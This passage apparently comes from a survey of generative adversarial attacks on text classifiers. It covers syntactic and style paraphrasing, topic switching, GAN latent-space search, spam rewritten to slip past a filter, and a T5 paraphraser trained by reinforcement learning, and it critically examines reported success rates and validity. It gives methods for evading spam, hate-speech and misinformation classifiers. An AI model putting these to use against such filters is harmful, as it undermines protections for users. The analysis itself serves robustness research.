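The baseline was back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back into English with no control over syntax. It also had ten attempts per input, which were the translation system's ten most probable outputs. An example counts as broken if the classifier labels the original correctly but mislabels at least one paraphrase.

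| Task | Attack | Examples broken | Validity | Broken after retraining | Test accuracy before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% | 83.1%, 83.0% |
| Sentiment | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% | 83.1%, 82.3% |
| Entailment | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% | 82.1%, 82.7% |
| Entailment | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% | 82.1%, 82.0% |

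These are percentages of all held-out examples, including those the classifier already got wrong, so the attack success rates would be somewhat higher. If the sentiment classifier was about as accurate on these examples as on the test set, SCPN's success rate was around 50%.

SCPN probably broke more examples because it changed the sentences more. Back-translation mostly swaps words, such as "frailty" for "weakness", and 28.7% of its outputs kept the original's template. *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) later reported that back-translation matched a target template 29.0% of the time, less often than copying the input (33.6%). The paper's own network, which learns to rebuild sentences from unordered words and a parse, reached 71.0%.

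Paraphrase quality doesn't seem to explain the gap. On general sentences, raters judged 62.3% of SCPN's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, compared with 65.0% for back-translation.

The validity figures come from 100 adversarial examples per method and task, each labelled by three crowd workers. With so few examples, chance could explain both SCPN's higher validity on sentiment and its lower validity on entailment. More than a fifth of SCPN's apparent successes were invalid, but it still leads on both tasks when the share of examples broken is multiplied by the share of successes judged valid.

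Retraining the classifiers on SCPN's paraphrases made them harder to break, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the training paraphrases used the same templates as the attack, so Iyyer and colleagues caution that the result shows robustness only to those templates. The result may not hold for newer classifiers either. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) found that adding SCPN's examples to the training data usually lowered the newer classifiers' accuracy.

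### Writing without feedback

SCPN generates all its paraphrases before the victim classifies any of them, so the victim's outputs don't affect the choice of template or the wording. The attack succeeds only if the victim happens to misclassify one of the paraphrases.

The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. Suppose each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of fooling the victim. With k paraphrases, the attack succeeds with probability

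1 − (1 − 0.05)^k,

which is 40% for ten paraphrases and 64% for twenty. Real paraphrases of the same sentence have much in common, and some sentences are harder to misclassify than others, so extra templates would help less than this. Iyyer and colleagues suggest using feedback from the victim to choose templates, but leave it to future work.

SCPN does need few resources to run, because it works without feedback. OpenAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, has a version that writes one paraphrase for each of ten fixed templates, submits them all, and returns the first one that fools the victim. One template specifies a bare noun phrase and another a question, whatever the input. This version also omits the original filter on overlap and similarity.

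*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) compares this version with seven other attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. The attacks targeted an LSTM, BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model. On single sentences that might contain propaganda, SCPN changed 54% of the predictions with about 12 queries per text, while TextFooler changed 72% with 62. SCPN's rewrites were also less similar in meaning to the original sentences, scoring 0.38 on average, compared with 0.65 for TextFooler's.

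On full news articles, SCPN changed 82% of the predictions, slightly more than TextFooler's 77%. But its rewrites scored only 0.09 for similarity of meaning, so they had almost nothing to do with the articles. OpenAttack's code limits each rewrite to 40 words or pieces of words, which probably explains much of this. A classifier hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it changes its prediction when an article is reduced to one sentence.

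### StyleAdv: changing the style

StyleAdv controls the style of a paraphrase instead of its syntax. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) reasoned that style doesn't affect the true label in most classification tasks, so an attack should be able to change it freely. StyleAdv rewrites each input in the styles of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics.

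STRAP, a system introduced in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020), does the rewriting. In training, one language model paraphrases texts in a particular style, such as Shakespeare's, into plain English, and a second learns to turn the plain versions back into the originals. To transfer a new sentence, STRAP first makes it plain and then applies the second model trained on the target style. In an example from Iyyer's lecture slides, *Paraphrase generation* (2020), "O, wilt thou leave me so unsatisfied?" becomes "Oh, you're gonna leave me unsatisfied, right?" and then, as a tweet, "Ooh yall will leave me unhappy lol".

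StyleAdv submits the paraphrases to the victim one by one. If several fool it, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original. If none do, it changes STRAP's random seed and tries again, up to a limit of 50 queries. Like SCPN, it doesn't use the victim's outputs to write the next paraphrase. For a review that called a film about hell houses "an eye-opener", only the tweet-style paraphrase fooled the classifier in the first round. It began "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea about pentacostal practices", which is still positive.

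Qi and colleagues tested StyleAdv and SCPN on BERT and two smaller models of the same type, with the same limit of 50 queries. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Task | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SCPN | 52.8% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Film reviews | StyleAdv | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Hate speech | StyleAdv | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
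| News topics | SCPN | 33.0% | 30.9% | 51.0% |
| News topics | StyleAdv | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |

StyleAdv's examples were also more fluent. Against BERT on film reviews, they averaged a perplexity of 229 and 1.2 grammatical errors, compared with 553 and 3.2 for SCPN. Both attacks did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues suspect that this is because the classifiers rely on particular abusive words, which are hard to replace by paraphrasing.

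The human ratings are much less impressive. Qi and colleagues sampled 200 adversarial film reviews per attack and had three people judge whether each kept its original sentiment. By majority vote, 49.5% of StyleAdv's examples and 43% of SCPN's did. So about half of StyleAdv's successes on film reviews weren't classifier errors, even though Qi and colleagues had chosen STRAP partly because they expected it to preserve sentiment.

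Part of the problem may be how the attack selects its examples. BERT classified 91.7% of the original reviews correctly, so if a paraphrase turns a positive review negative, BERT will usually label it negative. An attack that tries up to 50 paraphrases and keeps one that changes the prediction will therefore tend to select paraphrases that changed the true label. More attempts raise the success rate, but they also give the paraphraser more chances to change the true label by mistake and have that counted as a success. The same effect could help explain why SCPN's validity on film reviews was 77.1% in the 2018 experiment and 43% here. The LSTM in the earlier test was less accurate, so more of the changed predictions may have been errors by the classifier.

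*A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes a later attack, also from 2024, that uses style transfer to give an optimization algorithm more candidates to search through.

### CAT-Gen: changing the subject

*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) goes further and changes what the text is about. It attacked a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews by switching the product category, for instance from kitchen goods to phones, which should leave the sentiment intact. Because the rewrite deliberately alters the original meaning, the attack depends entirely on the true label staying the same.

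Training has three stages. First, an encoder-decoder learns to copy reviews, while a separate classifier learns to recognize ten product categories. Next, the decoder learns to write a version of each review that the category classifier assigns to a different category. (Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that would block the gradient, so during training the decoder outputs weighted mixtures of words.) In the last stage, the attack tries every other category for each review and selects

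a* = argmax over a′ ≠ a of [ −log p(y | s_{a′}) ],

where a is the original category, s_{a′} is the review rewritten for category a′, and p(y | s_{a′}) is the victim's confidence in the original label. This uses the victim's confidence scores, which SCPN and StyleAdv don't need, but with ten categories there are only nine alternatives to compare. The victim's accuracy fell further as Wang and colleagues made more categories available.

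One review began "amazing knife, used for my edc for a long time", and the reviewer had "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". CAT-Gen changed the knife to a phone case and "only switched because" to "only problem because". The classifier then labelled the review negative. A reader would probably still call it positive, but the rewrite adds a complaint.

CAT-Gen's rewrites overlapped less with the original texts than those of TextFooler or the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Their BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, was 38.8, compared with 68.9 for TextFooler and 64.3 for the genetic attack. CAT-Gen's rewrites also had the lowest perplexity of the three attacks under two of three language models, while TextFooler's had slightly lower perplexity under the third.

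CAT-Gen's rewrites also worked well on classifiers they weren't made for. Wang and colleagues collected examples that fooled a convolutional network and trained the same network again from scratch. The new copy classified 84.7% of TextFooler's examples correctly but only 49.3% of CAT-Gen's. An LSTM classified 85.6% of TextFooler's examples correctly and 51.5% of CAT-Gen's.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CAT-Gen finds more meaningful weaknesses. But invalid examples would transfer well too, since any good classifier should label a review negative if its sentiment has actually become negative. The paper gives no human ratings to confirm its assumption that changing the category preserves the sentiment, so these results aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

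The same doubt applies to the retraining results. Adding CAT-Gen's examples to the training data raised accuracy on new CAT-Gen examples from 49.3% to 92.5%, and on ordinary reviews from 91.9% to 92.4%. But if many of the labels were wrong, the classifier may partly have learned to recognize CAT-Gen's writing. Its accuracy on TextFooler's examples barely changed, from 84.7% to 84.4%. Training on TextFooler's examples instead raised accuracy on CAT-Gen's only to 52.7%.

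## Adversarial examples from generative adversarial networks

SCPN and StyleAdv learn to paraphrase from pairs of sentences. Other early generative attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had already been very successful at producing images.

A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposing goals. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial items and estimates the probability that each one is real. Write D(x) for that probability. In the standard objective, as Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, set it out, the discriminator D tries to maximize the following quantity and the generator G tries to minimize it:

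E over real x of [log D(x)] + E over generated x′ of [log(1 − D(x′))].

Training alternates between the two networks. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)), so an item that is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output gets 0.75. In theory, training ends when the two distributions match and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every item.

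The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change the output slightly to make it look more real. This works for images because the generator can make a pixel 1% brighter, but there is no word 1% of the way from "good" to "great". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the main obstacle to text GANs. A small change to the generator's weights usually leaves its choice of word unchanged, so the gradient carries no information.

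SeqGAN avoids the problem by using reinforcement learning. The generator writes a whole sentence, receives the discriminator's score as a reward, and becomes more likely to produce the words in high-scoring sentences. To score an unfinished sentence, SeqGAN completes it several times at random and averages the discriminator's scores. Other methods apply the discriminator to continuous vectors instead of words, or replace each word with a weighted mixture of words. Each of the three attacks below uses a different one of these solutions.

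*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) points out that "adversarial" has two meanings here. In "generative adversarial network" (GAN) it refers to the contest between the two networks during training, and in "adversarial example" to an input designed to cause an error. An ordinary GAN doesn't produce adversarial examples, because its output only has to look real. "Adversarial training" is also ambiguous. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data, and notes that it means something else for GANs.

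### Searching a space of sentence vectors

Zhao and colleagues use a GAN to build a space of vectors in which nearby points should correspond to similar, natural sentences. The attack then searches this space for a sentence that changes the victim's prediction.

In the text version, an encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and a decoder turns codes back into sentences. A generator turns latent vectors, which are random vectors of 100 numbers, into artificial codes. A critic, which acts as the discriminator, compares the artificial codes with the codes of real sentences. Because the critic receives only codes, which can change by tiny amounts, its gradient can reach the generator.

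This is a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train. Its critic C gives each code a score instead of a probability, and the objective is

min over G, max over C of E[C(code of a real sentence)] − E[C(G(z))],

where z is a random latent vector. The difference between the two average scores estimates how far apart the real and artificial codes are.

The fifth part is an inverter, which reverses the generator by finding the latent vector for a given sentence. It learns to return vectors that follow the same distribution as the random vectors and from which the generator can rebuild the original code. Training used unlabeled sentences of up to ten words from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for the entailment task.

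Write I(x) for the latent vector of the sentence x, and G(z) for the sentence that the generator and decoder produce from z. The attack looks for

x* = G(z*), where z* = argmin over z̃ of ‖z̃ − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x).

The attack looks for the nearest latent vector whose sentence gets a different prediction. The victim classifier may be a black box, so the search can't follow a gradient and has to try vectors at random.

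The simpler of the two search procedures works outwards:

1. It samples 100 vectors at a distance of at most 0.01 from I(x), turns each into a sentence, and queries the victim with it.
2. If no prediction changes, it samples 100 more at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on.
3. Once at least one prediction changes, it returns the sentence whose vector is closest to I(x).

The second procedure, called hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range. If it finds a sentence that changes the prediction, it reduces the outer limit to that sentence's distance and samples again. If it finds none, it moves the inner limit halfway towards the outer one. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, it searches thin layers further in for a closer sentence that also changes the prediction, and stops after a set number of failures in a row. Zhao and colleagues report that the second procedure is about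 four times as fast as the first and gives similar results.

The attack is generative, but it runs a new search for each input, which takes many queries. The average distance between I(x) and the final vector gives a rough estimate of how many. This distance was 0.12 for the weakest of three entailment classifiers and 0.26 for the strongest. At 100 queries for every 0.01, the simple search would need roughly 1,200 queries against the weakest and 2,600 against the strongest. If the hybrid search's fourfold speed-up comes entirely from fewer queries, it would need about 300 and 650. TextFooler used 166 queries on short film reviews, which are longer than the entailment sentences.

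### A changed prediction is not enough

The objective requires a different prediction but does not constrain the true label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that a small enough change to the vector keeps the sentence in the same class. Their samples suggest that this assumption is risky. Sentences near "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include "A man is playing an accordion" and "A man is playing with an elephant". These have similar patterns but different meanings, which can easily change the true label in the entailment task.

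The paper gives six rewrites for two sentence pairs. In the first pair, the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" contradicts the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling". In the second, the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral to the premise "The man walks among the large trees". The attack rewrites only the hypothesis. The classifiers are a simple model that averages word vectors, an LSTM, and a TreeLSTM, which also uses grammatical structure. The last column gives the label a careful reader would probably choose, assuming as usual that both sentences describe the same scene.

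| Victim | Rewritten hypothesis | Prediction before and after | Probable true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | The man is walking by the dog. | Contradiction, entailment | Contradiction |
| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | Contradiction, entailment | Contradiction |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | Contradiction, neutral | Contradiction, or neutral if this is another man |
| Word average | The man is lost at the woods. | Contradiction, neutral | Neutral |
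| LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | Neutral, contradiction | Neutral |
| TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | Neutral, contradiction | Contradiction |

Three of the six examples are clearly valid, including "walking by the dog". That phrase changes the meaning, but "entailment" is wrong because the man still can't be grilling at the same time and the premise doesn't mention a dog.

"Lost in a bed" is not a valid adversarial example, because a man walking among trees is not in bed, so the TreeLSTM's new answer is right. "Lost at the woods" isn't really an attack, because as printed, the classifier got the original wrong and the rewrite right.

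Both of the invalid or doubtful rewrites of correctly classified sentences are for the TreeLSTM, the most accurate of the attacked classifiers at 89%. With only six examples this could be chance, but the search method makes such a pattern likely. The simple search has no maximum distance and continues until some prediction changes. A more accurate classifier labels more of the nearby sentences correctly, so the search has to go further and eventually reaches sentences whose true label is different.

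A small human evaluation by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. It used 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question. Participants judged 86% of the rewrites for the LSTM grammatical and 81% similar to the original, compared with 78% and 58% for the TreeLSTM. The researchers didn't ask participants for the label, so the attack's validity is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues mainly propose the distance as a way to compare classifiers without labelled data, and their result is more convincing for this use. Over 1,260 test sentences, the average distance rose with accuracy, from 0.12 for the word-average classifier (62% accurate) to 0.14 for the LSTM (70%) and 0.26 for the TreeLSTM. The comparison can work even if some rewrites are invalid, as long as better classifiers require larger changes.

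They also applied the search to Google Translate, where the missing condition matters less. They looked for English sentences that contained two particular verbs but lost one of them in the German translation. One result was "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation left out the eating. Any such sentence reveals a dropped verb, even if its meaning is far from the original sentence's, because the test compares the translation with the new sentence.

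### DANCin SEQ2SEQ: the victim as discriminator

Wong trains a generator to rewrite spam so that a filter accepts it. The filter replaces the discriminator, so the generator is rewarded for fooling the filter rather than for producing realistic text. The attack requires access to the filter's scores.

For an original message x and a rewrite x′, the reward is

R = λ_adv · Q(x′) + λ_sim · cos(J(x), J(x′)).

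Q(x′) is the victim's confidence that the rewrite is not spam. J is an "impartial judge", an encoder that Wong trained to reproduce emails without reference to their labels, and the cosine measures how similar the two messages are to it. The weights λ_adv and λ_sim add up to 1. Training follows the estimated gradient

(R − b) · ∇ Σ log p(x′ₜ | x, x′₁ … x′ₜ₋₁),

where b is a running average of earlier rewards. If a rewrite earns more than the average, all its words become more probable in that context. If it earns less, they become less probable.

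In this "GAN-inspired" attack, the victim classifier stays fixed, unlike the discriminator in a GAN, which learns alongside the generator. The same nonsense text can therefore fool a spam filter indefinitely, whereas a discriminator would learn to recognize it.

The experiment used emails from the energy company Enron, with about 17,000 spam messages and 16,500 legitimate ones. Wong cut each message to 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and kept a vocabulary of 4,628 tokens. The victim was a naive Bayes classifier with 96.0% accuracy, which adds up the evidence from individual words and ignores their order. Wong then trained the generator on 1,717 new spam messages, and in a second experiment on the 171 of these that the victim classified with the least confidence.

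The printed examples show how little the victim's confidence usually moved. A message gets past the filter only if the value exceeds 0.5.

| Training messages | λ_adv | "Not spam" before | "Not spam" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,717 | 0.5 | 0.00008 | 0.002 |
| All 1,717 | 0.8 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| All 1,717 | 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| All 1,717 | 0.95 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Least certain 171 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
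| Least certain 171 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Least certain 171 | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.984 |

Only the last rewrite fooled the victim classifier. The original was a common scam in which the sender claims to be the son of a late president. The rewrite contains the phrase "am kind of of president - president president ceo", so it is ungrammatical and would no longer work as a scam. In another example, "smart spam control" became "enjoy internet control", but the victim had already given the original a 0.99 probability of being legitimate, so there was no spam classification to change.

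The reward formula may be partly responsible. It uses the probability itself, so the rise from 0.00008 to 0.002 in the first row adds only about 0.001 to the reward. A fall of 0.002 in the cosine would cancel this out. So for most spam, the generator gets almost no reward for the small improvements that might eventually add up to a successful attack. A reward based on the logarithm of the probability would have given these improvements more weight.

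Wong reports three kinds of failure. The first is that the meaning drifts, especially when λ_adv is high. A message about "winning notifications" from a lottery agency became one about "our teens health health promotions". The second is reward exploitation, or reward hacking, in which the generator collects a high reward without doing the task. It strung together words that were common in Enron's legitimate mail, as in "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro". Naive Bayes ignores word order, so it classified these strings as legitimate with enough confidence to outweigh the penalty for dissimilarity.

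The third failure is mode collapse, in which a generator produces the same few outputs whatever the input. In every experiment, the generated text deteriorated into repetitive, nearly meaningless words within one to four passes through the training data. Wong therefore couldn't measure a success rate, and suggests adding a real discriminator that keeps learning to tell human text from machine text.

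### Writing adversarial reviews from scratch

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, combine an attack on a fixed victim classifier with discriminators that keep learning. Their system can rewrite an existing review or write a new one from scratch. For example, if the user asks for a negative review, the system tries to write one that readers find negative but the victim classifies as positive.

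Checks on similarity or entailment no longer apply when there is no original text to compare the output with. The condition for an adversarial example becomes h(x′) = k and f(x′) ≠ k, where k is the requested class. The attack therefore works only if the generator actually writes a text of class k.

The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns a review into a distribution over latent vectors, and its decoder writes a review from a sampled vector and the requested class. The total loss is

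L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + Σ L_disc.

- L_VAE is low when the decoder can reproduce the original review and the latent vectors stay close to a standard normal distribution. The second requirement makes it possible to draw a random vector later and get a plausible review.
- L_adv = −log P(y_t | x′) is low when the victim is confident in the wrong label y_t. The weight φ sets how much this matters.
- L_disc is the GAN objective. There is one discriminator for each class, so the discriminator for negative reviews learns to distinguish real negative reviews from artificial ones, and the generator tries to fool it.

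To let gradients through, the system uses the Gumbel-Softmax method. If u_k is the decoder's score for word k, g_k is random noise and t is a "temperature", the word gets the weight

exp((u_k + g_k)/t) / Σ over j of exp((u_j + g_j)/t).

At a low temperature, one word gets nearly all the weight, so the mixture is close to a single word but still changes smoothly. The victim and the discriminators receive the corresponding mixture of word vectors. Giving the victim these mixtures requires white-box access to it during training, though not afterwards.

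The attack targeted a convolutional network. When rewriting existing reviews, it succeeded on 87.1% of short film reviews and 92.8% of IMDB reviews. TextBugger, which misspells words or replaces them with synonyms, succeeded on 85.1% and 90.5%. Two methods that shift word vectors along the gradient and then pick the nearest real word had success rates below 37%.

One rewritten IMDB review changed "read the novel" to "love the book" but still ended with "i think it sucks". This is a valid adversarial example because the review is still negative, but the victim classifier went from 98% confidence in a negative label to 94% confidence in a positive one. Other rewrites are less fluent, such as one that changed a short review's praise for tension that "keeps you in your seat" to "makes you feel your seat". Both rewrites keep much of the original word order, so in this mode the generator behaves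 much like a word-replacement attack.

The system generated a text in 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger, but training took about one hour for the short reviews and three for IMDB. Because it saves 0.036 seconds per text, it has to produce 100,000 short reviews or 300,000 IMDB reviews to make up for the training time. The two datasets contain only about 10,700 and 50,000 reviews, so the system saves time overall only when it writes new ones. Generating a million would take roughly four hours after training.

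The most informative experiment removed the discriminators. "Success" here means that the victim assigned the text to the wrong class.

| Reviews | Discriminators | Success rate | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | With | 90.2% | 75% |
| Short film reviews | Without | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | With | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | Without | 94.3% | 12% |

The discriminators slightly lowered the attack's success rate, but without them, about six out of seven of the short texts that people checked were invalid. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to get a positive review classified as negative is to add words like "bad", which make readers find it negative too. The discriminator for positive reviews makes this harder, since few real positive reviews look like that.

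The ratings cover only 100 texts per setting and don't include rewrites of existing reviews. The paper doesn't report how many people rated the texts or whether they knew the requested class.

The discriminators also made the text more fluent. The reported "perplexity" fell from 7.32 to 2.79 on short reviews, but the paper's formula leaves out the final exponential. If the logarithms are natural, the ordinary perplexities would be about 1,500 and 16.

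To test variety, Ren and colleagues generated a million texts. On average, less than 18% of a text's four-word sequences occurred in the training data, so the system wasn't simply copying reviews. They classed more than 70% of the texts as unique, meaning that each shared less than 80% of its four-word sequences with any other single text.

Retraining the victim model on generated examples raised its accuracy on new generated examples from 0 to over 90%, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews remained stable. As with SCPN, the new examples came from the same generator, so the improvement may not extend to other attacks.

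### Why text GANs gave way to pretrained models

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) found in *Language GANs Falling Short* that GANs write worse than language models trained in the usual way, which is to maximize the probability they assign to the next word of real text. Many researchers had hoped GANs would write better because a GAN learns from its own complete sentences. Earlier comparisons had often measured quality but not variety, which favours a generator that repeats a few good sentences.

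Caccia and colleagues compared GANs with ordinary language models over a range of temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes a language model choose its most probable words more often, which improves quality and reduces variety. In one test, an LSTM with known probabilities supplied the "real" data, so they could compute the quality of a sentence exactly as its negative log-likelihood under that LSTM (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best GAN 6.91. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. Ordinary models also did better when both quality and variety were measured, and they took less computation and were easier to train. Caccia and colleagues tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and 50 of the ordinary model.

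For attacks, pretrained paraphrasers had two further advantages. They write fluently before attack training begins, whereas the GAN attacks had to learn English from fewer than 30,000 emails or reviews, or from very short sentences. Paraphrasers also learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, while a GAN learns only what real sentences look like, so a sentence about an electric guitar can end up near one about an elephant. Later attacks kept Wong's idea of rewarding both misclassification and similarity, but applied it to a pretrained paraphraser.

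GANs don't seem to have returned as attacks on text classifiers in 2025 or 2026, but the underlying idea has returned in language model training. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher, with a discriminator that learns to tell their answers apart. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation. Wu and colleagues go further by using a single language model as both generator and discriminator, and note that earlier text GANs were limited to small models.

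Keeping training stable still takes extra steps. According to *SODA* (2026), the student and discriminator in the method by Chi and colleagues first need a warm-up stage of ordinary training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps showing the discriminator the student's older answers to make the discriminator's reward more stable.

Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, have largely replaced GANs for images, but they too have rarely been used to attack text classifiers. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found one early diffusion attack on text classifiers and called this line of work "essentially uncultivated".

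SPARTA (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) is the recent attack most similar to that of Zhao and colleagues. It also searches near a sentence's latent vector, but uses a pretrained autoencoder with a billion parameters instead of a GAN. It attacks models that mark the part of an image a question refers to. SPARTA samples vectors from a normal distribution around the original, decodes them, and uses reinforcement learning to shift the distribution towards questions that produce worse answers. A penalty on the squared distance from the original vector keeps the search nearby.

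On one victim model, SPARTA reduced the accuracy of the marked area by at least 5% for 48.7% of questions, while asking a language model for a paraphrase did so for 30.9%. Both figures count only paraphrases that an automatic judge accepted as valid. Zinkovich and colleagues checked the judge against human labels for 310 pairs and found that people had rejected about a third of the paraphrases it accepted.

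## A T5 paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning to attack

Roth and colleagues took a pretrained paraphraser built on Google's language model T5 and used reinforcement learning to train it against a single victim classifier, rather than training a GAN. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019), Vijayaraghavan and Roy had already used reinforcement learning to train a generator to attack film-review and news classifiers, but their generator was a variant of the older LSTM design.

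One successful attack started from the sentence "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million", which the victim labelled negative. The paraphraser changed "decreased" to "were limited", and the victim then labelled the sentence neutral, although the figures still show a fall.

The experiment is also the most direct comparison of generative and search attacks, because Roth and colleagues ran nine search attacks on the same victim classifiers with the same automatic checks.

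### The reward

In each pass through the training data, the paraphraser writes one new version x′ of every original x. If F_y(x) is again the victim's confidence in the true label y, the reward for x′ is

r = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · [F_y(x) − F_y(x′)])),

where δ is 1 if x′ passes five checks and 0 if it fails any of them:

1. An entailment model gives a probability below 0.2 that x′ contradicts x. This stands in for the condition that the true label stays the same.
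2. The embeddings of x and x′ have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
3. A grammaticality classifier gives x′ a probability of at least 0.5 of being acceptable.
4. The lengths of x and x′ differ by at most 30 characters.
5. x′ doesn't begin or end with a contrasting phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless", unless x does.

DANCin SEQ2SEQ used a weighted sum as its reward, so a rewrite could make up for low similarity by fooling the victim. The T5 paraphraser gets no reward for a rewrite that fails a check, no matter how strongly the rewrite fools the victim.

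Two more terms complete the training signal:

R = r − b(x) − 0.4 · D.

The baseline b(x) is the average reward of 48 rewrites of the same original, which the paraphraser produces each time its progress is measured. It is high for sentences that the paraphraser can already attack easily. D measures how far the paraphraser has drifted from its original state. If π is the current paraphraser, ρ the paraphraser before attack training and T the number of tokens in x′, then

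D = [log π(x′|x) − log ρ(x′|x)] / T.

D is large when x′ is much more probable under the trained paraphraser than under the original one, which is often a sign of bad English. Training raises the probability of x′ if R is positive and lowers it if R is negative.

Suppose the victim is 95% confident that a sentence is negative, and a rewrite that passes every check lowers this to 80%. The reward r is 35 × 0.15 = 5.25. If earlier rewrites of the sentence had an average reward of 3 and D is 1, then R = 5.25 − 3 − 0.4 = 1.85, and the rewrite becomes more probable. If the same rewrite had failed a check, r would be 0, and subtracting the baseline of 3 would result in a penalty, with R = 0 − 3 − 0.4 = −3.4.

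The reward reaches its cap of 10 once the victim's confidence in the right label has fallen by 10/35, or about 0.29. A fall from 95% to 66% therefore earns the full reward, even though a victim with two labels would still predict the right one. The rule for ending the training does distinguish this failure from a success, since it uses the attack success rate on separate validation texts.

### Comparison with nine search attacks

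The first two tasks used film reviews and sentences from financial news, with the financial sentences labelled positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. The classifiers under attack were small relatives of BERT. Roth and colleagues kept only texts of up to 32 tokens, because the original paraphraser was trained on texts of about that length. This left 2,972 reviews for training and 359 for testing, and 1,370 financial sentences for training and 159 for testing. The paraphraser wrote 48 candidates for each test input, and the attack succeeded if at least one passed the checks and was misclassified.

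The nine search attacks were built with TextAttack. Three follow the published designs TextFooler, BAE and IGA (a genetic attack). All nine had to pass the paraphraser's five checks, and they could not alter stop words or change the same word twice. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per input in brackets.

| Attack | Film reviews | Financial news |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model candidates, beam width 2 | 39.6% (42) | 39.0% (58) |
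| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE, replacement only | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
| Language-model candidates, beam width 5 | 69.4% (282) | 69.2% (290) |
| Embedding neighbours, beam width 5 | 79.4% (327) | 64.8% (498) |
| Language-model candidates, genetic search | 69.1% (425) | 69.2% (463) |
| Embedding neighbours, genetic search (IGA) | 86.9% (512) | 76.1% (860) |
| Language-model candidates, beam width 10 | 77.2% (790) | 75.5% (697) |
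| Language-model replacement, insertion and deletion, beam width 5 | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

With about 50 queries, the paraphraser beat TextFooler by 18 percentage points on film reviews. On financial news it beat TextFooler by 37 points and used fewer queries. The strongest search had a higher success rate than the paraphraser on both tasks, but needed 20 to 28 times as many queries.

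That search differs from the one in the fourth row mainly in that it can also insert and delete words, which raised the success rate on film reviews from 69.4% to 93.9%. The paraphraser can do both too, so some of its lead over TextFooler probably comes from having more kinds of rewrite.

On average, 19.6 of the paraphraser's 48 candidates succeeded on film reviews and 27.6 on financial news. An attacker who needs only one success could therefore often stop well before the 48th query. The search attacks return a single example because TextAttack stops at the first success. It is unclear how many more queries they would need to find others if they continued, so successes per query are a poor basis for comparing the two families.

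Roth and colleagues also report their peak success rates inconsistently. Their discussion of the rates gives peaks of 61.9% for film reviews and 82.0% for financial news, while both of their tables give 85.5% and 88.1%, and they don't explain the difference. The higher figures are more likely to be right because the tables agree with each other. If the lower figures were right, TextFooler would have beaten the paraphraser on film reviews.

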